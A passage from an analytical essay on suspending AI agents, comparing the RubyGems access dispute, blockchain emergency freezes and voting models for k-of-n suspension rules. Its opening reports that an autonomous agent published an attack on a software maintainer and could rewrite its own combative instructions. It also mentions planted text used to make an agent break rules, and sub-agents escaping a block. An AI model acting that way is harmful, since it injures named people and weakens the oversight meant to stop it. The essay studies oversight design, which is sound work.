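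Wikipedia's bot policy requires each bot's user page to identify its operator's account, so that an editor who sees a problem knows whom to contact. This helps only when operators follow the policy, and neither TomWikiAssist's operator nor HermeneuticMind's had applied for approval. Stopping those bots still depended on an administrator being able to block their accounts without the operators' help.

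### What rests on the operator's word

The account's activity on GitHub is public, including the rejected code, the attack, the apology and when each appeared. Much of the rest comes from the agent's anonymous operator, who has an interest in playing down their own part. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said they had given the agent little guidance, had not told it to attack Shambaugh and had not read the article before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry response, the operator claims to have replied only that it "should act more professional".

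The operator's account is also the source for the agent's use of several providers, and for much of what is known about the file of plain-English instructions that set the agent's personality. The file told the agent not to back down and to defend free speech. The agent's blog carried a matching version, but the operator could write to the blog too, so the match is weak confirmation. The file also gave the agent permission to edit it, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines were added.

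Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The round-the-clock activity and the speed at which long, error-filled posts appeared support the first explanation, but the operator could still have given a short instruction at the decisive moment. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well write such an attack unprompted, but noted that it would be easy to tell one to do so.

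The uncertainty matters more for how much blame the operator deserves than for who should be able to suspend the agent. Asking the operator to stop the agent would have been useless if they had ordered the attack, and slow if they were merely inattentive. In both cases, GitHub was best placed to act without them.

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now forbids bots and agents from opening proposals or posting comments on their own. If a user harms the project through irresponsible use of AI, maintainers may ban them, report them to GitHub, or both. The guide also makes contributors responsible for what they submit, but maintainers can hold someone responsible only if they can find the person behind the account.

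## What happens when the power to revoke is misused?

Wikipedia's block on TomWikiAssist was easy to defend because the operator had never asked for approval. The best records of disputed revocations concern human contributors. Unlike them, an agent has no livelihood or standing in a community to lose, but its operator may lose income and its users may lose a service they depend on. The permission systems are also the same, so an administrator can misuse them against an agent in much the same ways.

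### The RubyGems dispute

Ruby Central, a US nonprofit, pays for RubyGems.org, the distribution site for Ruby software. In 2025 a small team of volunteers and part-time contractors ran the site and maintained RubyGems and Bundler, two programs that Ruby developers use to install software. The code for all three was in one GitHub organisation, a shared account. Five team members were its owners and could add or remove anyone, including one another.

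It was unclear who had the right to control the account. Ruby Central had funded much of the work since merging with another nonprofit in 2021, and said the merger had made it responsible for both programs. Brockmeier (2025), in *The RubyGems.org takeover*, found nothing in the merger agreement that transferred control of them. However, the account also held private code for running the live site, and members of certain GitHub teams could deploy new versions of the site. Ruby Central could not fully remove someone's access to the site without changing their access on GitHub.

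*RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Richard Schneeman, who wrote it, joined Ruby Central's open source committee a month after the events and was its only remaining member when he published the report, so he is not a neutral observer. But he took his record of the access changes from GitHub's logs, which are more reliable than memory.

Two of the five owners, André Arko and Samuel Giddins, were leaving Ruby Central. Arko had given up a paid advisory role in June to protest the choice of a conference speaker, though he kept a paid on-call shift. Giddins resigned as security engineer in August. Arko told Brockmeier that both had made clear they would keep maintaining the code. On August 25 Arko announced rv, a tool he was building with Giddins that might eventually replace RubyGems and Bundler. The next day Marty Haught, Ruby Central's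 director of open source, told the committee that he had already been planning to speed up Arko's removal and that rv made it more urgent. Haught was not an owner, so he needed someone else to remove Arko.

On September 9 he asked Hiroshi Shibata, one of the other owners, to change the permissions. That evening, US time, Shibata removed three owners, Arko, Giddins and Martin Emde, and added Haught as an owner. The three could still edit the code of both programs and deploy new versions of the site. Schneems says Haught had wanted the change but had not made clear to Shibata when to make it.

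On September 14 Arko said he would find someone to restore his access whether Ruby Central approved or not. The same day, Emde proposed written rules that would require a team vote before removing an active owner. Late on September 15, US time, Shibata gave all three their access back at Ruby Central's request, but Haught stayed on as an owner. Two days later he held a video call with the maintainers. All four who spoke objected to a Ruby Central employee keeping control of the account.

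### The second removals

Ruby Central's board voted on September 18 to end Arko's and Giddins's access to the live site and to suspend their right to change the code until they signed new agreements. At 17:56 UTC Haught removed both men from GitHub, along with Emde and David Rodríguez, Bundler's most active contributor. Emde was not leaving, but Ruby Central feared that someone would let the others back in. Haught had meant only to take back the extra powers Rodríguez had gained the week before.

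Haught removed much more access than he intended because he did not know that removing someone from the top level of the account also cancels their access to every project beneath it. GitHub offers no way to undo this, so the person has to accept a new invitation. Within an hour Haught had written to all four to apologise. He called the removal temporary and said the board had forced him to act because of legal risk.

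That evening Colby Swandale, another owner, invited Emde back, and Shibata cancelled the invitation 14 minutes later. Ruby Central also removed 15 other developers from GitHub teams. Fourteen had contributed nothing since 2022 or earlier. The other, Ellen Dash, had been active that year. None of them received an explanation at the time.

Dash resigned from her paid role the next day and made the dispute public. In her statement, reposted as *Ruby on Rails in danger?* (2025), she called the changes a hostile takeover and said that every maintainer except Shibata had lost access on September 9, but the logs show only three removals that day. Josef Šimánek, who writes as simi, still had all his access until he gave it up on September 23. In *Why I leave Ruby Central* (simi, 2025), he argues that if Ruby Central had really been removing risky operators, it should have removed him too, because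 he also operated the live site.

Schneems calls the departures a walkout and quotes one maintainer who used the term. This is true of Šimánek and partly true of Rodríguez, who turned down an invitation to return. It is misleading about Arko, Giddins and Emde, who had already lost their access and had no open invitation to return. Dash had also lost her access before she resigned.

### The password nobody changed

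Besides Rodríguez's accidental loss of access, a mistake let Arko keep some of his. RubyGems.org runs on Amazon's cloud service, where a root account can override every other account. According to Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* (2025), staff cancelled Arko's personal keys on September 18 but did not change the root password, which he shared with two staff members. At 04:35 UTC the next morning, someone used the old password to set a new one, and two minutes later cut other users' privileges. Nobody at Ruby Central noticed for eleven days. On September 30, Arko told Haught by email that he still had access. Staff then found that their copy of the password no longer worked and recovered the account with a reset about an hour after his email.

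In *The RubyGems "security incident"*, Arko (2025) says he locked the account to protect it. His colleagues' permissions had disappeared, returned and disappeared again, and Haught's apology didn't fit what was happening, so he feared somebody had hijacked accounts. He left Ruby Central's email address on the root account so that it could recover control. Ruby Central describes the same steps as an attempt to lock out its staff and obstruct recovery.

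Some of the evidence counts against Arko. He says he was acting as the primary on-call engineer, but more than ten hours earlier Haught had emailed him to say that on-call shifts were paused and to ask for an invoice. Arko's email of September 30 disclosed his access but did not mention the new password. In his favour, one reset was enough to recover the account, and Ruby Central found no sign that anyone had copied data or damaged the site. The log could have looked much the same whether he was guarding against a hijacker or taking revenge.

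Later audits did not settle the matter. In *Towards an Amicable Resolution with Ruby Central*, Arko (2026) writes that three audits found no evidence of harm and hopes they will end the accusation against him. According to a daily.dev summary of a statement by Ruby Central's board, the independent audit was inconclusive because logs were missing.

### Why did Ruby Central act?

The accounts conflict most over motive. Ruby Central's first public statement, *Strengthening the Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler*, cited a rise in supply chain attacks, in which criminals corrupt software that other programs rely on. The danger was real, and schneems notes that attackers used phishing that same month to steal the access tokens of a maintainer on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. But Brockmeier points out that RubyGems.org's own recent trouble had come from outsiders publishing malicious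 packages, which removing maintainers would not stop.

Ruby Central later gave a second reason. In August, Arko had offered to do on-call work in exchange for the site's download logs instead of pay. His consultancy would analyse the logs and sell data about how companies use Ruby software. Ruby Central said the logs held personal data and the proposal crossed ethical and legal lines. Arko says he wanted information only about companies.

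A third explanation is financial pressure from a sponsor. Drapper (2025), in *Shopify, pulling strings at Ruby Central, forces Bundler and RubyGems takeover*, relied partly on anonymous sources. He reported that Shopify, by then Ruby Central's main sponsor, had threatened to withdraw its funding unless Ruby Central took control of the code and kept Arko out. A former Shopify employee said two ex-colleagues had assured him that the company made no such threat. Ruby Central's *Source of Truth Update* (2025) says that the deadline for the changes was internal and that no sponsor had set one. But Freedom Dumlao, a Ruby Central board member, had written in September that the board had less than 24 hours to decide whether to put controls in place or lose its funding.

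The logs and messages that schneems published show that by August 26, Haught already wanted Arko out. That was more than a week before the conference where, according to Drapper's source, someone made removals a condition of funding, so the idea did not begin there. But pressure over funding remains a plausible reason the board hurried to vote on September 18, before it had agreements ready for the maintainers to sign.

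### Why the dispute escalated

Any owner could remove all the others, so whoever acted first could take control. Emde told Brockmeier that after the restoration any one of the returning owners could have removed Haught and Shibata, but that Ruby Central had asked them "not to seek revenge". They held back, and within three days they had lost their access again. Ruby Central's committee was just as worried. On September 9 one member warned Haught to expect retaliation and said the maintainers might remove his access. In February, Arko had already removed the owner who held control on Ruby Central's behalf.

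If an agent's operator is also an administrator, a dispute over the agent could become a fight between administrators. Suppose one administrator suspends the agent, the operator restores it, and the first administrator then removes the operator as an administrator. The outcome now depends on who controls the list of administrators, regardless of what the agent did. Giving more people the power to suspend an agent may get it stopped sooner, but if they can also remove one another, more people can start a fight like this.

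Outsiders could not check the security reason Ruby Central gave. GitHub shows people's roles in a project only to members who can change its code, so the wider Ruby community could not see who had lost what access. Ruby Central's board does not publish its minutes, and it declined to say which individual had posed the risk, citing privacy and legal reasons. Such secrecy can be justified, because describing an unfixed security hole helps attackers exploit it, but an organisation with a weak case could say the same thing. When a platform suspends a customer's agent for "suspicious activity" and gives no details, the customer cannot check the reason either.

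No one had a procedure for departures either. Ruby Central had no written list of the access that someone leaving should lose, which helps explain why it removed too much from Rodríguez and too little from Arko on the same day. The projects' own rules dealt with other situations. RubyGems allowed committers to lose their access after 12 months of inactivity, which could justify many of the team removals but not Dash's. Bundler's *Team changes* required the existing team to reach consensus before inviting a new member. Arko (2026) says in *Four months of Ruby Central moving Ruby backward* that the rules also required maintainers to approve removals, and that Ruby Central put the same requirement into the rules it proposed afterwards.

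A similar problem can arise when an agent's operator leaves. If an employee sets up an agent for a project and then changes jobs, the agent may keep running under credentials that nobody remembers to cancel. Or a colleague may cancel everything connected with the employee and stop an agent that others still need.

Finally, no neutral body could hear an appeal. Mike McQuaid, who had helped write the governance rules of Homebrew, another open source project, met both sides and tried to mediate. He concluded that Ruby Central had managed things poorly, but he had no power to restore anyone's access. The two sides turned to lawyers instead. Arko claimed the trademark on Bundler's name, and Ruby Central threatened to sue him over his use of the root account. According to Arko, Ruby Central's lawyer said in March 2026 that he had reported Arko to the FBI. On July 30, Arko wrote in *Ruby Central's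 Destructive Legacy* (2026) that the dispute was still unresolved.

The suspensions that Ruby Central had called temporary never ended. Arko (2025) wrote in *We want to move Ruby forward* that after more than six weeks, Ruby Central had not reversed any of its changes or offered the promised agreements to the people it had removed. By then, Ruby's creator had announced that the language's core team would take over RubyGems and Bundler. The six former maintainers started gem.coop, a rival to RubyGems.org. By Arko's count, Ruby Central had lost six of RubyGems.org's seven operators by July 2026.

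### A vote can be disputed too

A rule requiring several people to agree would not have prevented the second removals, because Ruby Central's board approved them by vote. The dispute was over which group should vote. Existing directors choose new ones, and the maintainers had no say. When Haught consulted Swandale and Rodríguez on September 9, both opposed pushing Arko out of the open source work without his consent. A vote among the owners might have protected him, but it would also have let people who were leaving Ruby Central vote on their own access.

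PEP 13, the governance document of the Python programming language, gives authority to a steering council of five people elected by the core developers. The council can remove a core developer against their will only by a two-thirds majority, or at least four of the five votes, and it cannot delegate that decision. The core developers can dismiss the council, also by a two-thirds vote.

In August 2024 Python's steering council suspended a core developer for three months, on the recommendation of the group that handles complaints under the project's code of conduct. The announcement did not name him, but other developers soon identified him as Tim Peters, who had worked on Python since its early years. It listed several alleged faults, including that he had posted too often in a debate about changing the bylaws of the foundation that supports Python.

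Some developers complained that the announcement neither quoted nor linked to the posts in question, so readers could not judge them. Others thought the council was punishing dissent, because Peters had objected to the proposed change. The council faced these complaints even though it was elected and had an agreed procedure. But the suspension had an end date, and the argument was mostly about whether it was fair and never put control of the code in doubt.

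An agent's case should be easier to document than Peters's. The council had to consider his privacy and that of anyone who had complained about him. An agent has no privacy of its own, so a project can remove any user data from the agent's log and publish the rest.

### Other ways to misuse the power

People who can't suspend an agent may be able to trick someone who can into doing it. In December 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook, said it had removed a network of accounts in Vietnam that sent false complaints about critics of the government. Some targets had received thousands of complaints. A platform that automatically suspends an agent after a set number of complaints would be open to the same tactic. An attacker could also make a complaint true by planting text that leads the agent to break a rule, then reporting the agent.

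An attacker can also steal an administrator's account or impersonate an administrator, like the stranger in Perez's example who copied an owner's display name. The npm attackers captured a maintainer's tokens, and a thief with an administrator's tokens could suspend agents. The thief might start with an agent that scans for malicious code, so that nothing raises an alarm when the real attack begins. This can happen quickly, since it took only two minutes to cut other users' privileges at RubyGems.org. Requiring a second administrator to agree would stop a thief with one stolen account, but only if that account can't change the rule or add administrators.

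A company may also want to shut out a competitor's agent. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an agent that could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon said the agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and put customers' data at risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon, which has its own AI shopping assistant, was bullying a smaller rival. Both could be right, since a company can have a sound security reason to block an agent and also profit from blocking it.

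## What does waiting for agreement cost?

Requiring a second person to agree can prevent some of these abuses, but an agent keeps working while people confer. Organisations built on blockchains have some of the best records of the harm done by such delays. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. It records the time of every transaction, so investigators can measure how long a theft went on before somebody stopped it.

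These organisations also rely on programs that nobody supervises step by step, such as smart contracts, which are stored on a blockchain. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (Axelsen, Jensen and Ross, 2022) explains that a smart contract carries out its instructions unconditionally and irreversibly for as long as the blockchain runs. People can intervene only if the designers left them a way to do so. A multi-signature key, or multisig, controls an account and works only when a set number of its holders sign. An emergency council is a small body with limited powers to act in a crisis. In a token-holder vote, everyone who owns the organisation's tokens can vote or delegate their votes, usually with one vote per token.

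### How long each kind of decision takes

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026, most of them thefts. In 104 of these, no emergency power could have helped, for example because the loss came from a fraud or a currency's collapse. The other 601 involved $9.6 billion. Somebody used an emergency power in 130 of them. For 52 interventions, the researchers examined who acted, how fast and with what result.

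| Who decided | Cases | Median time to contain | Average success | Money protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Emergency council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| Vote | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

The success rates are averages of incident scores, not the share of incidents that ended well. For example, a 2025 theft on the Sui network scores 73%, which is roughly the share of the stolen money that the thieves failed to keep.

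Five cases can't establish that votes are slow but work best, though the table seems to suggest it. In two of them, on the Sui and Gnosis networks, somebody else froze the money before anyone voted. Those two recoveries, $162 million and $9.4 million, add up to almost exactly the $0.17 billion credited to votes. Two other votes also followed thefts. Only MakerDAO's vote in March 2023 dealt with a crisis still under way, when USDC, a digital dollar, fell below its intended value. Elem and Talmon themselves say that success in these cases is closer to recovery than to containment.

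Councils' lead over key holders is fragile too. It is only 16 points, and with nine cases, changing one score from 100 to 0 lowers the average by 11. Incidents also were not randomly assigned to decision-makers. Councils protected about $98 million per case and key holders about $14 million. An organisation with more money at stake may both appoint a council and pay for better monitoring, which could explain councils' better results.

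The times are more trustworthy, at least for votes, since a vote that must stay open for two days can't stop anything within an hour. But the key holders' 30 minutes doesn't measure how quickly one person can act, because the group mixes accounts that any one holder can use with accounts that need several signatures. In 2024, for example, the lending service Liqwid gave its core team a single-signature switch, meant to halt part of its market within 5 to 15 minutes, alongside a panel that needs four signatures.

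The medians also leave out the 471 incidents in which someone might have intervened but nobody did. Some of the organisations involved had no emergency power, but in others the people who held it may have failed to agree in time. If so, the medians understate the downside of requiring agreement. Detecting an attack can also take longer than deciding how to respond. After thieves took $625 million from the Ronin network in March 2022, six days passed before anyone noticed.

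An organisation could also wait weeks for a vote that reflects less agreement than it seems to, because one delegate may largely decide the result. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 organisations that let token holders delegate their votes. In the median organisation, the largest delegate controlled about 42% of the delegated votes. In about two-thirds of the organisations with a known minimum turnout, the largest delegate could meet that minimum alone.

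### Putting a price on delay

Elem and Talmon propose that an organisation choose the emergency rule with the lowest expected cost:

ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σ Pr[h] × (Time(m) × DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m))

Here m is a rule for who may intervene and how widely, h is a kind of incident, and Σ means adding up the results for every kind of incident. The other terms are:

- **Pr[h]**: the probability of that kind of incident.
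- **Time(m)**: how long people take to contain an incident under the rule.
- **DamageRate(h)**: the loss for each unit of time until they do.
- **BlastRate(m)**: the harm that the intervention does to uninvolved people. Despite its name, it is a single amount that does not grow with time.
- **CentralizationCost(m)**: what the organisation loses because the power exists, even if nobody uses it, since users may trust the system less.

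Suppose an organisation faces a 10% chance each year of a theft that drains $100,000 a minute. If key holders stop it in 30 minutes, the expected loss is $300,000 a year. If a council takes 75 minutes, the expected loss is $750,000 a year. If both options harm bystanders equally, the council is the better choice only if leaving the power with key holders would cost the organisation more than $450,000 a year in lost trust.

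Fewer than 50 of the 601 cases account for about 80% of the losses, so a rule that is fast enough for a typical theft may still be too slow for the largest ones.

The formula assumes damage continues at a constant rate, so it overstates the cost of long delays. Under the formula, a week's wait in the example would cost about $1 billion, even if the organisation had only $50 million to steal. At that rate, the thief would take all $50 million in a little over eight hours, and further delay would not add to the loss.

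The formula also has no separate term for a wrongful suspension. BlastRate covers the side effects of responding to an incident, so the risk that someone uses the power in bad faith has to go into CentralizationCost, the hardest term to estimate. Elem and Talmon multiply an organisation's market value by a discount for the type of rule, then adjust the result for public opinion. They measured opinion by running 271 online posts through a program that scores the tone of words. The average score was +0.028, close to neutral on a scale from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that this term and BlastRate are aids to thinking, and that a designer can't expect to measure either with confidence.

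### Narrow and broad interventions

Elem and Talmon also compared interventions that stopped an account or a single feature with those that stopped an entire service or network. The narrow interventions had a higher average success score (43.5% against 40.4%), a higher median score (25.8% against 10.0%) and a shorter median time (90 minutes against 114).

These figures show no benefit from stopping everything. However, responders may have chosen a narrow intervention when they knew which account was at fault, and a broad one when they did not. The researchers also had no direct measure of harm to bystanders.

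A narrow freeze can also leave other routes open. In November 2025 the Sonic network froze a suspected thief's accounts within two hours, but the thief still got away with 78.5% of the money. The freeze blocked direct transfers from those accounts, but the thief used signed approvals to move the money through another address. Sub-agents with their own tokens can similarly escape a block on an agent.

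### Freezing first and voting later

On May 22, 2025, attackers drained about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network. According to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*, they moved about $61 million to another blockchain. Sui's validators, who run the computers that process the network's transactions, then refused to process any from the attackers' two accounts, which left $162 million stuck on Sui.

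Five days later, the validators began voting on whether to take the money back. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* gives the rules. Each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, the tokens committed to it. Validators holding more than half of the total stake had to vote yes or no, and the yes votes had to outweigh the no votes. The Foundation excluded its own stake to stay neutral, although the recovery plan relied on a loan from the Foundation. Voting could last a week but ended after two days, with 90.9% of the stake in favour. The approved change allowed only two transactions, one from each account, to move the money into a wallet that needed four of six signatures.

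The vote kept Cetus's users waiting for their money, but the thieves could not take any more because the validators had already frozen the accounts. If the vote had come first, the thieves would have had two more days to move the remaining $162 million. The validators voted only on whether the network should take the money back, and they had no option to lift the freeze. A true ratification would need that option, because it lets a group either confirm or cancel an earlier suspension.

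A slower vote can harm anyone whose property a council has frozen. In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. On October 30, the security council of the Arbitrum network moved some of the stolen assets to an address from which only a token-holder vote can release them. *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) values the moved assets at $30 million.

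Binance asked for the assets back on November 5 and expected the process to take about 49 days, according to 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). The steps include one week of discussion, one week for a preliminary poll, two weeks for a binding vote and a wait of about 18 days before the transfer. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the vote reached its minimum turnout, with 160.6 million tokens in favour.

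Binance had already covered its customers' losses, so it could wait, but someone whose savings the council had moved by mistake might face the same seven-week wait. Binance also promised to compensate the council's members for any claims against them, which suggests that people who use an emergency power may face personal legal risk.

### When nobody can press pause

Balancer, another exchange, designed its second-generation trading pools so that its team could pause them only for a fixed period after launch. After that, users could be sure that nobody could interfere with a pool. By November 3, 2025, that period had ended for many older pools, and an attacker had found a rounding error in their code.

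*How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reports that the attacker took $128.64 million across six networks in under 30 minutes. Smaller withdrawals may have continued for longer, since Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) described money still leaving more than two hours after the first alert. According to AMBCrypto, Balancer later put the theft at $121.1 million and said it and others had protected or recovered $45.7 million of this.

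Balancer's team could still pause the newer pools. Rekt's *Balancer* says that automatic controls triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that every newer pool with a working pause had stopped a minute later. Nobody could pause the older pools, so the number of people who had to agree made no difference there. Even in the newer pools, someone who spent half an hour finding a colleague to agree would have acted after most of the theft was over.

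Elem and Talmon recommend that a pause power expire only after the code has passed set security checks, rather than on a fixed date. That advice is harder to apply to agents, because an operator can switch an agent to a different model at any time. A year of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that nobody will need to suspend the agent.

### Giving up a power after using it

Some of the money stolen from Balancer was in tokens that StakeWise, another service, had issued. StakeWise had an emergency multisig with seven members, only one of them from its core team. According to DL News' *Balancer hacker loses $20m after StakeWise uses loophole to take back funds*, the members gave StakeWise's wallet temporary power that night to create and destroy the tokens. They destroyed those in the thief's wallet, created the same number in wallets that StakeWise controlled, and then withdrew the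 power. The operation recovered about $20.7 million.

The same power could have destroyed any user's tokens, and an attacker might have tricked the members into using it or found a way to use it directly. StakeWise said the power should be used only once, and in *Renounce osETH & osGNO Token Contract Ownership From the DAO Address* it asked token holders to give it up. StakeWise acknowledged that this would limit future development of the tokens, and suggested delaying the change on one network until a planned product had launched. DefiLlama's *StakeWise* records that the vote closed on December 12 with 100% in favour. The multisig remains, but only to block malicious decisions by the token holders.

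StakeWise accepted that it might be unable to reverse the next theft, because it thought the standing power was more dangerous. The vote was not a judgement that the recovery had been wrong. The proposal did not discuss a narrower power, such as freezing a balance for a few days.

### A shutdown that punished its users

MakerDAO, now called Sky, issues a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. It once had an emergency shutdown that a minority of its token holders could trigger, as a defence against a serious bug or a hostile majority. To trigger it, holders had to pay tokens into a contract until the total reached a threshold, and they lost those tokens permanently even if the shutdown never happened.

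In May 2022, MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold* proposed increasing the number of tokens needed to trigger an emergency shutdown from 100,000 to 150,000. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, an analysis from the same year, tested whether an attacker could profit from a shutdown at the higher threshold. The attacker would borrow tokens and sell them, trigger the shutdown, and buy the tokens back after the price collapsed. At $1,500 a token, triggering the shutdown would cost $225 million. If the attacker borrowed 110,000 tokens and the price fell to $75, the trade would earn $156.75 million, leaving a net loss of $68.25 million. On the same assumptions, triggering the shutdown at the old threshold would have cost $150 million, leaving a profit of $6.75 million.

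But the higher threshold also made honest use less likely. At least ten wallets would have had to take part, and a holder who learned of a serious bug would do better to sell their tokens than to destroy them. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* adds that whoever deposited tokens first would reveal the plan, and the majority could then disable the shutdown before others joined. Holders also did not agree on when a shutdown would be justified, as nothsa, alec and artem_gordon (2022) noted in *Forum at a Glance*.

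In May 2025, a proposal by Sky (2025) disabled the shutdown by setting the threshold to infinity. The proposal made many other changes for a move to a new token, so the earlier objections may not have been the reason. Sky does have narrower powers. ChainSecurity, which audited them, describes prepared emergency actions that skip the usual delay before a decision takes effect.

The shutdown would have benefited everyone, but the burden would have fallen only on the people who triggered it. A volunteer administrator who expects to spend a week defending a suspension has a similar but weaker reason to leave it to somebody else.

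### The case against emergency powers

Many critics object to anyone holding these powers. After the Binance theft, issuers of digital dollars and others froze about $3 billion. In *Masks Off*, Torpey (2026) accepts that this probably prevented billions in losses. But he argues that much of the industry's decentralisation is "more theater than technical reality", since the companies acted much as banks do. People who chose these systems so that no company could block their money did not get that protection. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains in which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add the ability with fairly small changes.

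Santi (2026), in *Crypto*, calls such freezes private justice with no judge or deadline. He accepts that freezing stolen money protects victims, but if a company freezes someone's savings by mistake, that person may be unable to pay the rent. The companies also earn interest on the money they freeze, by his account hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, so they have little reason to hurry. A deadline would answer part of this objection. At Lido, another blockchain service, a committee can order a pause without a full vote, but only for up to 14 days.

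Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. Elem and Talmon give the example of Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948, partly because other laws depend on it.

A vote does not rule out abuse either. In 2025 Sky passed an emergency proposal that doubled borrowing limits and cut the collateral required from 200% to 125%. Its backers said it would protect Sky from an attempt to capture its voting system. Rekt's *Emergency Powers* reports that a process that normally takes a month took a few hours, and that critics were silenced. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* describes objections to the lack of transparency. A vote protects people partly by giving them time to object, so rushing it removes much of that protection.

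### What carries over to agents

Delay is unusually harmful in a blockchain theft because somebody is deliberately emptying a fund and nobody can simply cancel the transactions. An agent that makes poor edits to a wiki is seldom trying to do damage before administrators can stop it, and volunteers can restore the pages. At 20 edits a minute, taking 75 minutes to stop it instead of 30 would allow 900 more edits. Volunteers would spend very little time on these if they could undo them all with one command, but 15 hours if they had to check each edit for a minute.

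An agent that makes payments, deletes files without a backup or publishes private information is much closer to the blockchain cases. The argument for letting one person act alone therefore depends on both how fast the agent works and whether people can undo the harm. Some harm is also hard to quantify. Elem and Talmon's formula would need a figure for the harm MJ Rathbun's article did to Shambaugh, and any figure would be a guess.

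Two other terms in the formula need changing. BlastRate is a single amount for the harm of an intervention, however long the intervention lasts. If an agent removes vandalism, suspending it for three hours does roughly three times as much harm as suspending it for one. CentralizationCost may be close to zero on Wikipedia, where editors already accept that an administrator can block any account, but it could be much higher on a commercial platform, where customers may pay for an assurance that nobody will stop their agent without good reason.

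Volunteer projects may also be slower than the blockchain organisations in the table. Balancer had automatic monitoring from a security company, whereas a small wiki may depend on whichever volunteers are awake. If it takes an hour for the first administrator to see a message, getting agreement from the three that a rule requires could take most of a day.

The order of events in the Sui case does apply to AI agents, and Wikipedia already uses it when an administrator blocks a bot before the community discusses a ban. The Arbitrum case is a warning about restoring access. If an administrator suspended a hospital's booking agent by mistake, the hospital could not wait seven weeks for a vote to restore it.

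## How many people should have to agree?

Each extra vote required to suspend an agent reduces wrongful suspensions but delays needed ones. The size of these effects depends on how often people misjudge an agent and how quickly they reply. A simple probability model can estimate both.

### Five administrators and one report

Suppose a project has n holders, meaning people who can vote to suspend an agent. When somebody reports an agent, each holder judges the case independently. A holder supports suspending a harmless agent with probability f and a harmful one with probability d. Let p stand for f or d, depending on the agent. The probability that the holders suspend it is then:

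- 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if any one of them can act alone, since the agent keeps running only if all of them decline;
- pⁿ if all of them must agree;
- the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every j from k to n, if at least k must agree. C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n.

Suppose five holders each support suspending a harmless agent 5% of the time (f = 0.05) and a harmful one 70% of the time (d = 0.7). These figures are illustrative. Suppose also that each holder takes two hours on average to reply, and that reply times follow an exponential distribution, so someone who has already taken three hours is no more likely to reply in the next minute than someone who has just seen the message. The first reply arrives after an average of 2/5 of an hour. The second takes another 2/4 of an hour, because four people are left, and so on. On average, the third reply therefore arrives after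 about 1.6 hours and the fifth after about 4.6.

These times are lower bounds because some replies will be no. The last column of the table allows for this by giving the average wait for enough yes votes, counting only the cases where a harmful agent gets them.

| Votes needed | Harmless agent suspended | Harmful agent suspended | Wait for that many replies | Wait for that many yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
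| 1 of 5 | 0.226 | 0.998 | 0.4 hours | 0.6 hours |
| 2 of 5 | 0.023 | 0.969 | 0.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0012 | 0.837 | 1.6 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00003 | 0.528 | 2.6 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.168 | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours |

Requiring three votes instead of one almost eliminates wrongful suspensions, but it leaves about one in six harmful agents running. Requiring unanimity leaves five in six running. That is much worse than letting a single named person decide, which would leave three in ten running.

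### When do three votes cost less than one?

Elem and Talmon's cost formula can be adapted to count wrongful suspensions separately:

Cost(k) = (1 − h) × F(k) × W + h × R × H(k)

Here h is the share of reports that concern harmful agents, F(k) is the probability of suspending a harmless agent, and W is the damage done by suspending it. R is the damage a harmful agent does per hour, and H(k) is the average number of hours it runs after the report.

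Suppose half of all reports concern harmful agents, and the operator stops a harmful agent after 12 hours if the vote fails. H(k) is then 0.7 hours when one vote is enough, 1.9 hours with two and 4.1 hours with three. More than half of the difference between one vote and three comes from votes that fail, and the rest from slower agreement.

The 3-of-5 rule causes less expected harm than the any-one rule when a wrongful suspension does more harm than a harmful agent does in 15.4 hours. That threshold is the extra time a harmful agent runs under 3-of-5 (3.46 hours) divided by the reduction in the probability of a wrongful suspension (0.225). At that threshold, however, 2-of-5 causes only about half as much expected harm as either. It causes the least of the five rules whenever a wrongful suspension does as much harm as a harmful agent does in about 6 to 106 hours, so a project that compares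 only "anyone" with "a majority" would overlook the best rule in that range.

If an agent on a wiki makes 20 bad edits a minute and a volunteer needs a minute to check each one, volunteers need 20 hours to check an hour of its edits. A wrongful suspension would then have to prevent about 308 hours of useful work before requiring three of five people to agree was better than letting any one of them suspend the agent. Blocking a spelling bot for an afternoon would prevent far less. But if a volunteer can undo an hour of bad edits in ten minutes, the threshold drops to about two and a half hours.

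The share of reports that are false matters as much as the damage. If only one report in ten concerns a harmful agent, every break-even point falls to a ninth of its previous value, and the 3-of-5 rule beats the any-one rule once a wrongful suspension does as much harm as 1.7 hours of damage. A site whose users often report agents out of annoyance has good reason to require a second person to agree before suspending one.

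### How much one vote proves

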